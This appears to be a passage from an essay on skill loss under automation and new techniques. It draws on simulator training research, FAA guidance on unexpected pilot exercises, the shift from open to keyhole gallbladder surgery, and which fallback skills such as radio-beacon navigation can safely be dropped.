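Simulator practice has better support, at least for particular skills. Gan and Gan cite McGaghie and colleagues (2011), who found that simulation with deliberate practice (repeated exercises with feedback) taught specific medical skills better than traditional clinical training. It is less clear that people can use what they practised when a failure surprises them. A 2013 NASA study, described by the DOT Office of Inspector General, exposed pilots to abnormal events both in the predictable form common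 in airline training and in less predictable conditions. The researchers concluded that responses learned in training may not carry over well to real flights. The FAA's 2022 guidance accordingly recommends unexpected exercises, such as hand-flying a visual approach from 20 miles out with no flight director, automatic thrust or help from air traffic control.

### Skills that people can let go

Some skills are not worth what it would take to keep them. Surgeons once removed most gallbladders through a large cut in the abdomen. They now usually use keyhole surgery, working through small openings with a camera, which hurts less and lets patients recover faster. As a result, younger surgeons get much less practice at the open operation. Keyhole surgery is a new technique rather than automation, but the loss of practice is similar. Few patients would accept a larger wound to preserve a surgeon's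 old skill. *The generative paradox* also rejects preserving manual work "for its own sake".

Open surgery is the fallback when bleeding or scar tissue makes a keyhole operation unsafe. The surgeon then has to open the abdomen, often in a harder case than the ones on which earlier generations learned. A hospital can stop doing open surgery routinely and still need someone who can do it. That person could be an experienced colleague on call if the team can wait, but if the patient is bleeding heavily, it has to be someone already in the operating room.

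By the same reasoning, drivers can do without the ability to change gear but not the ability to steer. For pilots, navigating by radio beacon is a harder case. The pilots in Casner's study had mostly lost the habit without any effect on their daily work, and they would need it only if the computer failed and nobody on the ground could guide them. An airline could reasonably drop that skill if it had estimated how often this might happen and had another way to land the aircraft safely.
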